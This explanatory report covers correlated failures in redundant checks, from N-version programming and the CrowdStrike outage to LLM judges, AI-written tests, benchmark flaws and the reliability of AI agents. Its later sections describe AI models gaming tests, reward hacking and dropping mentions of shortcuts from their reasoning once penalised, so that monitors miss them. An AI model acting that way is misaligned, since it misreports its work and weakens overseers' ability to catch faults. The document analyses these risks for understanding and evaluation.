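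Voting still helped. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that groups of three versions failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the figure would have been about one in a million, so anyone who assumed independence would have understated the risk about fortyfold.

Their critics included Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming. He and three former students objected that the programmers had followed no prescribed method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a six-page specification left little room for diversity. They also cited their own later experiment, which used six versions written in six programming languages. Among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

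Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the critics had tested for independence. The critics' 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms, which left programmers less freedom than Knight and Leveson's six-page one. The strongest part of the reply is a replication by a group that was led by Eckhardt at NASA and included one of the critics. The group ran 20 versions of a different program on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence.

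The objection about scale is harder to dismiss, since students wrote all these programs and none was large. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they studied and did not claim that N-version programming is useless. More experiments would not help much for very high reliability. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level.

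### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several parts or checks fail together for the same reason. The cause may be a shared power supply, a shared misunderstanding or a shared program, as with Ariane's identical backup unit. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three redundant parts of a system.

The simplest way to include such causes in a calculation is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable all the units at once, and that the rest are independent. If each unit fails with probability q, then for n units

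P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

Take units that fail once in 1,000 uses, with β at 10%:

| Units | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 |

The second unit reduces the risk tenfold instead of a thousandfold, and the third barely reduces it further. Money for a third unit would be better spent on lowering β, for example by giving the second unit its own power supply. The model is crude because a shared cause may disable only some of the units. β is also hard to estimate when such events are rare. For two units that seldom fail, β roughly equals the correlation r.

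### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a routine update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). CrowdStrike's sensor is a program that monitors for attacks from inside the core of the operating system, where an error can stop the whole machine. Its updates contain patterns that the sensor compares with activity on the computer.

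CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the defect to February, when the company added a new type of pattern whose definition listed 21 fields. The sensor's code supplied values for only 20. Until July, every pattern of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. One of the patterns released on 19 July required a particular value there, which made the sensor read past the end of the list and crash.

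Several checks had passed in the meantime:

| Check | Why it passed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests during development | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test | Its test pattern matched any value |
| First releases to customers | Their patterns had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Validator for new patterns | It assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |

The tests and the early releases all left the same field unused, so more tests of that kind would also have passed. The validator checked the new pattern against the definitions file, which wrongly gave the number of inputs as 21. The tool engineers used to write patterns took its fields from the same file, so a pattern could match its definition and still crash the sensor.

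Finding the mismatch required comparing two numbers, the 21 in the definition and the 20 in the code. CrowdStrike has since made its build tools compare them automatically. It also added a test with a specific value for every field, and a check in the sensor that prevents reads past the end of the list. Any one of these could have caught the defect, because none relies on the definitions file being right.

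### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers now use language models to grade other models' answers, review their code and monitor their behaviour. These checks are less useful the more the models share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public collections, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models in the larger collection were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the smaller collection the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

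Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly, and concluded that flaws in the test sometimes caused models to agree on an answer. Kim and colleagues' measure also leaves out how often both models are wrong, so it can't replace r in the formula.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r directly. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. In terms of information, the nine votes were worth

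9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. The denominator is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of a sum of measurements. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member alone was right on 71.8%. People disagreed strongly on a third of the items, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. But Kohli also found that the panel's votes were equivalent to about two independent votes in a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

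The average correlation between checks doesn't determine how often they all fail together. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of defects, and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. All three might miss as few as 1% of defects or as many as 5.5%. At the upper end, the third check catches nothing that the first two both miss. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) therefore counted joint failures directly. All 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with an estimate of 2.3% based on correlations between pairs. On hard programming problems, 18 models all failed the same 5 out of 63. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from 2026. These counts are small, but when every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can give a correct one.

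Chen also found that question format affected how often all the models failed together. On 79 science questions, at least one model was right every time when they chose from a list of options, but all of them failed on 10 when they had to write their own answers. With enough models, some will guess the right option by luck, which makes the group look more diverse than it is. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often models will fail together in open-ended work such as writing software.

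Making one model more accurate may not help with the cases that every model misses. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes this in commercial systems for recognising images, speech and text between 2020 and 2022. When one system improved, it mainly helped people whom competing systems already classified correctly.

Pairing models from different developers did little to reduce shared errors in a study by Gorbett and colleagues. They tested 15 models that judged whether statements were true, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The effect was small because diversity reduces the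 term with r in the formula but leaves p² unchanged, and error rates varied widely from pair to pair. A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be better than a less accurate one from another family.

Shared mistakes also distort the marks that models give each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine models grade written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose answers and mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model got 51% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. Kim and colleagues explain that this can happen without favouritism, because a judge that would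 have given the same wrong answer will mark it as right.

### Tests written by the author of the code

An AI agent that writes a program often writes its tests too. If the agent has misunderstood the task, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding. They may also simply describe what the code does, because the agent has the code in its context when it writes them.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example from a real Java library. A function should report two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even if the program stores them in different formats. The faulty version reported that "abc" in one format was not equal to "abc" in another. A model that saw this code wrote a test that required the answer "not equal". The test passed on the faulty code and would have failed on the repaired version.

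Zhao and colleagues call such tests misguided. They gave 11 models 318 pieces of real code, each in a faulty and a repaired version. Seeing the faulty code made the models write more misguided tests and fewer that exposed the bug. One remedy was to have the model describe what the code was meant to do, then write the tests from that description alone. Adding the description was not enough if the model could still see the faulty code.

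Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured whether tests detect more faults when a model writes them before the code. They collected faulty programs that five models had written, leaving out those whose faults were easy to detect. Tests that a model wrote after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, while tests written before any code detected 25%. Asking the model to reason step by step made no real difference. Writing the tests first removes the influence of the code, but the same model still interprets the task both times. The 75% of faults still undetected may reflect shared misunderstandings, weak tests, or both.

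The problem also appears in repairs to larger programs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports on repairs that had passed AI-written tests. When researchers ran them against an evaluation that the repair system had not seen, 50 of 229 repairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed (22%), as did 58 of 176 by GPT-4o (33%). If the hidden evaluation was correct, the AI-written tests had missed errors in the repairs that failed. This can happen without the models deliberately gaming the tests. Passing a test is also weaker evidence that a repair is correct if the system used that test to choose or revise the repair.

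### When voting works

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) points out that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in N-version programming. Writing a program several times, as this method requires, used to cost several times as much. Voting can also be used within a task, by asking a model for each step more than once and comparing its answers.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. The player moves one disc at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and the system made all of them correctly. For each move, it sampled several answers from the model and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of every other answer. It also threw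 out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, which the researchers took as signs of confused reasoning.

Suppose each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. Even if all the wrong answers agree, the chance that a wrong move gets three votes ahead first is

e³ / (e³ + (1 − e)³)

If e is 0.2%, a system without voting would make about 2,100 mistakes over the whole puzzle, while a system with voting would have about a 0.8% chance of making any.

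But a low average error rate does not guarantee this result. If the model gives the same wrong move 60% of the time at just one step, a vote that requires a lead of three will choose that move 77% of the time. Requiring a lead of ten raises this to 98%. Voting makes the model's most common answer even more likely to be chosen, so the right answer must be the most common one at every step. Meyerson and colleagues noticed that a few steps needed far more votes than the rest, which suggests that difficulty varied even in this very regular puzzle.

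*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) states three assumptions behind majority voting: errors are independent, each voter is right more than half the time, and wrong answers tend to differ. On these assumptions, if five voters each have an error rate of 5%, the majority is wrong about 0.1% of the time. But suppose that all five make the same mistake on 1% of questions, and that their other errors are independent. The majority is then wrong about 1.1% of the time, and adding voters cannot bring that below 1%.

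The independence assumption is especially doubtful for repeated answers from one model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 265,000 answers to hard mathematics and science questions, with 50 samples per case. In one set of science results, the model was highly consistent in 77% of cases, but its answer was wrong in 48% of those. Repetition can correct occasional mistakes but not ones the model makes every time.

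The puzzle also made voting easy. A simple rule determines each move, so the system could count votes by checking whether answers were identical, and the work already came in small steps. But redesigning a database can be done in many acceptable ways, and two correct programs may look very different. For such tasks, someone must decide which answers count as the same or divide the work into steps small enough to compare, and a mistake in dividing the work affects every voter.

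Using different models can reduce shared errors if the models are about equally good. When Chen matched models for accuracy, a group of three different models beat three samples from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Without matching, majority votes among three models did worse on average than their best member, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. The gap was 10 points on the harder questions.

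## What happens when work is optimised to pass the check?

In most of the failures so far, nobody had shaped the work to fit the check. But people usually know that a check is coming, and passing may get them paid or simply end the task. An AI system may keep producing attempts until one passes. A check that worked well when nobody was optimising for it can lose much of its value under this pressure.

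### Goodhart's law

Passing a test is a proxy measure, something people measure or reward in place of what they want. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, described a weakness of such measures in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975). Central banks had found stable statistical relationships between the amount of money in an economy and quantities such as interest rates, and had tried to use them to guide policy. Goodhart remarked that such a relationship tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities.

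That wording gives no reason for the collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score also chooses a favourable error. A team times 50 versions of a program once each and keeps the fastest. Part of that version's lead is luck, and it will probably run more slowly next time.
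- Extremal: the proxy follows the goal over the usual range but not at the extremes. Splitting a 500-line function into shorter ones makes it easier to read. Splitting it into 500 functions of one line each makes it harder.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together without the first causing the second. Careful teams write many tests and also make few mistakes. If a manager orders a careless team to run every line of its program in a test, it can comply with tests that never look at the results.
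- Adversarial: someone with a different goal exploits the proxy. A company pays its programmers for each bug they fix, and one of them starts adding bugs in order to fix them.

These problems need different remedies. Timing each version of the program 20 times would solve most of the first problem, but counting the bug fixes more accurately would not help with the last.

### How far a high score overstates the work

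The regressional case has an exact solution if the errors follow a bell curve. Let V be the true value of a piece of work, N the error in measuring it, and S = V + N its score. Suppose that V and N are independent and normally distributed with means of zero, so that a score of zero is average, and call their variances σ_V² and σ_N². Define

k = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_N²)

The covariance between V − kS and the score S is σ_V² − k(σ_V² + σ_N²), which is zero. For these normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so V − kS averages zero whatever the score. The expected true value of work that scored s is therefore

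E[V | S = s] = ks

and it falls short of the score by

s − ks = s × σ_N² / (σ_V² + σ_N²)

If the error varies as much as the true value does, the shortfall is half the score. If the error's standard deviation is a third of the true value's, the shortfall is a tenth of the score. The shortfall grows in proportion to the score, so the highest scores are the most exaggerated, even when nobody has cheated.

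Suppose V and N both have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a team picks the highest-scoring of 100 candidates. On average, the winner scores about 35 and has a true value of about 18. With 10,000 candidates, the average score is about 54 and the true value about 27. The overstatement grows from 18 points to 27, but the true value also rises, so the team is still right to take the top candidate. It only needs to multiply the score by k before relying on it. On these assumptions, Strathern's wording is too strong, because the measure remains useful as a target.

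The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve would allow. As a simple stand-in, suppose one candidate in 1,000 triggers a bug in the scoring program that adds 100 points. Among 100 candidates there is usually no such case, and the winner's true value averages about 16. Among 10,000 there are usually about ten, and one of them wins. The winning score then averages about 121 and the true value about 11, so searching a hundred times as many candidates has produced worse work with a much higher score.

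Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examine the general case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent of the true values and only the errors have heavy tails, the expected true value of the selected work falls back towards the average as the required score rises. Extremely large errors are then much more common than equally extreme true values, so very high scores are almost always due to error. If only the true values have heavy tails, very high scores become more trustworthy. Someone has to examine the top-scoring work by other means to know which case applies.

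### Retrying until it passes

Selection also happens when a system makes one attempt after another and stops at the first pass. Suppose 60% of attempts are right and pass, 5% are wrong but pass, and the check rejects the other 35%. The share of accepted work that is wrong is

5 / (60 + 5) ≈ 7.7%

On a harder task, perhaps only 5% of attempts are right, while 5% are still wrong but pass. Half of the accepted work is now wrong because so few attempts are right. The check passes a smaller share of wrong attempts than it did on the easy task, 5 of 95 (5.3%) compared with 5 of 40 (12.5%).

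Without retries, the system would deliver a wrong answer on only 5% of the hard tasks and no answer on 90%. Retrying turns those visible failures into passes, but half of those passes are wrong answers.

The number of attempts therefore helps indicate how likely accepted work is to be wrong, and a record that shows only "passed" omits it. If half of a system's tasks are easy and half are hard, 13% of the work accepted at the first attempt is wrong. Almost all the tasks that pass only at the sixth attempt are hard, and 48% of the work accepted at that point is wrong.

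This arithmetic assumes that each attempt starts from scratch. An agent that reads the error message and revises its work can do better, because the message may reveal a real mistake. But the agent can also change the program just enough to pass the failed test, for instance by adding a special case for the one input the test uses. That raises the share of attempts that are wrong but pass, by an amount no one can calculate from the check's past record.

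### Drift without visible harm

An organisation can search in the same way without anyone intending it, as the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997).

Rasmussen pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The organisation loses too much money to survive beyond the first, the work is more than people can manage beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third. Managers push away from the first boundary by asking for efficiency, and workers move away from the second by finding easier methods. People constantly try small variations and keep the ones that save money or effort. This moves the work towards the third boundary, and people usually can't see how close it is, although they see money and effort every day.

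Backup safeguards make that distance even harder to see. If several protections stand between a mistake and an accident, someone can skip one and see no consequence, because the others still work. The danger of that shortcut then depends on whether other people, perhaps in other departments, have taken shortcuts with the remaining protections. In Rasmussen's account, the final trigger for an accident is often an ordinary variation in someone's work. If that person had acted differently, another variation would probably have triggered it eventually.

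A team gets only weak feedback when it drops a check. Suppose ten defects a year reach three independent checks, each of which misses 10%. About one defect per century gets through all three. If the team drops one check to save time, the rate rises to one per decade, but there is a 90% chance that no defect gets through in the first year. The team may conclude that the check was unnecessary. If it then drops another, the rate rises to one a year, but the chance of a first year with no missed defects is still 37%.

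The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger is a well-known case of such drift. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how engineers found heat damage to the seals of the booster rockets after several flights. They analysed the damage each time and judged it acceptable, and each safe return made it easier to do so again. Vaughan found that these decisions followed NASA's procedures, so they had passed the checks that applied to them. She found no rule-breaking by amoral managers.

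Rasmussen's model predicts the direction of drift but not its speed, which makes it hard to test. It also rests largely on accident investigations, which seldom cover organisations that noticed the drift and reversed it. It does explain why a long record without accidents is poor evidence that a safeguard was unnecessary.

### Code that passes its tests and maintainers' reviews

In software, it is possible to measure how far a check falls short of its purpose. Many open-source projects have maintainers who decide whether to merge a proposed change, called a pull request, into the shared program. Their judgement reflects what a project needs better than a set of tests does.

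SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem pairs a report of a bug or missing feature with tests taken mostly from the human programmer's solution. The AI model sees the report and the code but not the tests, and succeeds if its change passes all the tests.

In March 2026 the research organisation METR published a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for these problems. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 2024 to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 of 2025, had written the pull requests in response to 95 reports. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, but knew that the pull requests had passed tests. METR also told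 them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided every model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% acceptance received an adjusted score of 50%. METR counted changes that failed the automatic tests as rejected.

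After this adjustment, scores based on the tests were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than scores based on the maintainers' decisions, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Even allowing for the reviewers' inconsistency, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Across the three projects, the gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

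The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change:

- It had poor code quality, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.
- It broke other code.
- It did not properly solve the reported problem.

Only the last two are clearly false passes. The tests were not meant to measure style, so a rejection for poor quality shows that they covered less than the maintainers wanted. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but its passing changes also failed to solve the problem more often. With Claude Opus 4, many changes that would earlier have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models'.

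The baseline could be too high or too low. Some maintainers may have recognised a human change that was already in their program, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse. But maintainers also rejected 32% of the human changes, which shows how much depends on taste. On average, they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being acceptable. When METR counted any change above 80% as a success, the models still scored about half as high as they did on the tests.

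METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable changes. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer normally gets comments from the reviewer and tries again. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. The study covers only one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model dates from September 2025, so later models may do better.

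The gap between test scores and maintainers' scores doesn't prove that optimisation caused it, since the models never saw the tests and a gap could exist without any pressure to raise the score. Goodhart's law predicts that the gap will widen as developers work to raise the test score. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than maintainers' scores, but with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which could easily be chance.

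### Tests that reject correct work

A check can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the audited problems.

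About a third of the audited problems (35.5%) had tests that required a particular implementation. In one, the tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentioned, so correct programs that used another name failed. Another 18.8% had tests for things the description did not specify. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a human change that fixed three, so models that correctly fixed only the described bug failed. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

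These percentages apply only to hard problems, where flaws are likely to be more common. Across the whole benchmark, at least 82 of 500 problems (16.4%) are flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The audit seems to conflict with METR's study. METR showed maintainers a small set of changes that the tests had rejected, covering 27 problems, and found valid work in only one case. But METR checked whether the tests had wrongly rejected particular changes, while OpenAI checked whether tests could reject correct changes. A model that struggles with a problem may never write a correct change for a flawed test to reject, because it may get the problem wrong in other ways. METR's 27 problems were also neither a random sample nor a selection of the hardest.

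Flawed tests make a very high score suspicious. If models could solve none of the 82 problems without inside knowledge, a score earned without it could not exceed 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. OpenAI describes the problems as extremely difficult or impossible, so the ceiling is approximate. But its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included a statement that a later version of the software had introduced a parameter of that name.

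The likely source is training data, since the projects and their repairs are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorised. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their human solutions, in some cases word for word. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history so that a model can't look up the human solution, but these measures don't remove what the model learned in training.

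OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

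If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, then at least a tenth of all tasks are broken ones that the model passed. Some of these passes may be legitimate, since a model can guess an unstated requirement. Others may be false, because some broken tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete work through. The human engineers chose inadequate test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

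When a system retries, wrongly rejecting correct work also increases the share of accepted work that is wrong. In the earlier example, 60% of attempts were right and 5% were wrong but passed. If an overly strict test rejects nine out of ten right attempts, only 6% of attempts are right and pass. The share of accepted work that is wrong rises from 7.7% to 5/11, or 45%, although the proportion of attempts that are wrong but pass is still 5%.

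### Measuring whether a change deserves merging

One response is to make the check resemble its purpose more closely. In June 2026, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode, a benchmark built with more than 20 open-source maintainers who each spent over 40 hours on a task. FrontierCode grades a change against a list of criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to agree to merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

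Some criteria catch work that ordinary tests would pass. In one task, a model had to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was the same either way, so a test of the output would have passed. The benchmark treats this as a blocker because, if someone later changed where the function sent warnings, only the first line would go to the new place.

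FrontierCode also runs the agent's tests on the original, unrepaired program, where they must fail. This catches tests that merely check for the faulty behaviour. Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author tries to get a passing score with bad work, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The author also writes a correct solution that differs from the official one, to find out whether the criteria wrongly reject it.

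Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1. Its official solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. More criteria now concern thoroughness, such as whether an agent that fixes a reported bug also fixes the same bug in a neighbouring part of the program.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 (%) | Score on version 1.1 (%) | Points lost |
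|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5 | 54.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8 | 53.3 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6 | 47.6 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3 | 47.5 | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7 | 44.2 | 26.5 |

The gap between the highest and lowest of the five models' scores grew from at most 11 points on the older version to 28 on the newer one. The older scores did not show differences in how well the models do larger or more thorough work. Cognition changed the size of the tasks and the criteria together, so the comparison does not show how much each change widened the gap.

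Claude Fable 5.2 then raised the best score to 49.1%, Franzen (2026) reported on 9 November in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, although Carbon ran at a lower effort setting than Fable. At its maximum effort setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than it did at the next setting down.

The 49.1% score is not the share of changes that maintainers would merge. Changes that clear every blocker can still lose points for style, so the share without a blocker is at least as high as the score and probably higher. The score also isn't comparable with METR's figures, because those come from smaller tasks and reviewers' actual decisions.

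FrontierCode is still a proxy. A language model grades some of the criteria and may share blind spots with the models it grades. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which makes them less likely to leak into training data but also prevents outsiders from auditing them as OpenAI audited SWE-bench. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version of the benchmark "Not enough info". Developers also now have a reason to train their models to do well on the new criteria.

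### Pressure on the signs of cheating

When an AI model takes a shortcut that passes the check without doing the task, researchers call it reward hacking. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer and sometimes mention the shortcut there, so a developer who reads the reasoning can catch it. Penalising such passages discourages the model from mentioning shortcuts as well as from taking them.

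Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 100 of every 1,000 training tasks and mentions it in its reasoning 80 times. The developer then penalises every mention, and mentions fall to 20. The model may be taking fewer shortcuts, or it may still be taking 100 and mentioning only 20. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would see a 75% improvement in both cases. In the second case, unmentioned shortcuts have risen from 20 to 80, and the developer has lost a way of catching them. The developer has to inspect the work itself to tell the two cases apart.

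The second case fits Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant. Mentioning a shortcut usually goes together with taking one, but removing the mention does not remove the shortcut. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training makes certain sentences less likely and the model can take the same actions without them.

Shortcuts could also spread between agents that work together. If agents can see a teammate's work and whether it passed the check, a false pass lets bad work through and also shows the other agents what will pass.

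Suppose three honest agents see each shortcut, and each has a 40% chance of copying it. Each shortcut then leads to 1.2 new ones on average. Because that is more than one, the habit can spread through a large team from a single case. If the chance of copying is 30%, the average is 0.9 and the habit dies out. A company that tested one agent alone would not measure this spread, and could underestimate how often a team of such agents cheats.

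## Do errors compound when an AI agent works through a long task?

An agent reads its own earlier output as it works, so a mistake can spread within a single run as well as from one agent to another. If nothing corrects the mistakes and every step must go right, success becomes less likely with each added step, according to the product rule. Whether agents follow that rule has been in dispute since 2025.

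### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025) proposed the simplest model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using data from METR. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs for it, though an agent may take far less time, or more. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time.

Ord supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each human-minute of work, however much it has already done. Statisticians call this chance of failing next, given success so far, the hazard. With a constant hazard λ, the probability of completing a task of length t is

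S(t) = e^(−λt)

Setting this to one half gives the 50% horizon, T₅₀ = ln 2 / λ, which is the agent's half-life. Setting it to any other success rate p gives

T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of T₅₀ | Horizon if T₅₀ is 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.32, about a third | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15, about a seventh | 1 hour 31 minutes |
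| 99% | 0.0145, about a seventieth | 9 minutes |

Multiplying the success rates confirms the two main results. If three stretches of work each have an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 0.8³, or 51%. For 69 stretches at 99% each, it is 0.99⁶⁹, or 50%.

The model explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both. The model also predicts that all horizons grow at the same rate, since halving the hazard doubles them all. Consistent with this, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204.

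Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

### What task-length data can show

The predicted ratios fit less well. The model predicts that the 80% horizon is about three times shorter than the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter. A forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes.

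A more flexible formula, the Weibull curve, adds a shape parameter k:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data and found k below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) and withdrew the constant-hazard model.

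Whether the hazard is constant greatly affects the prediction for reliable work. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of about ten minutes under a constant hazard, but only 37 seconds under a Weibull curve with k = 0.6. METR fits a log-logistic curve instead, which matches the data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord reports that the log-logistic gives 99% horizons 20 times as long as the Weibull's, and that he cannot tell from the data which curve is right. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

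A falling curve of this kind can appear even if an agent does not become safer as it proceeds, because the long tasks and the short tasks are different tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The hazard is constant within every task. Average success is then 58% on one-hour tasks, 45% on two-hour tasks and 39% on three-hour tasks. If these figures are misread as one agent's progress through a single task, an agent still on track seems to have a 42% chance of failing in the first hour, 23% in the second and 13% in the third. The apparent improvement comes entirely from averaging easy and hard tasks together. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

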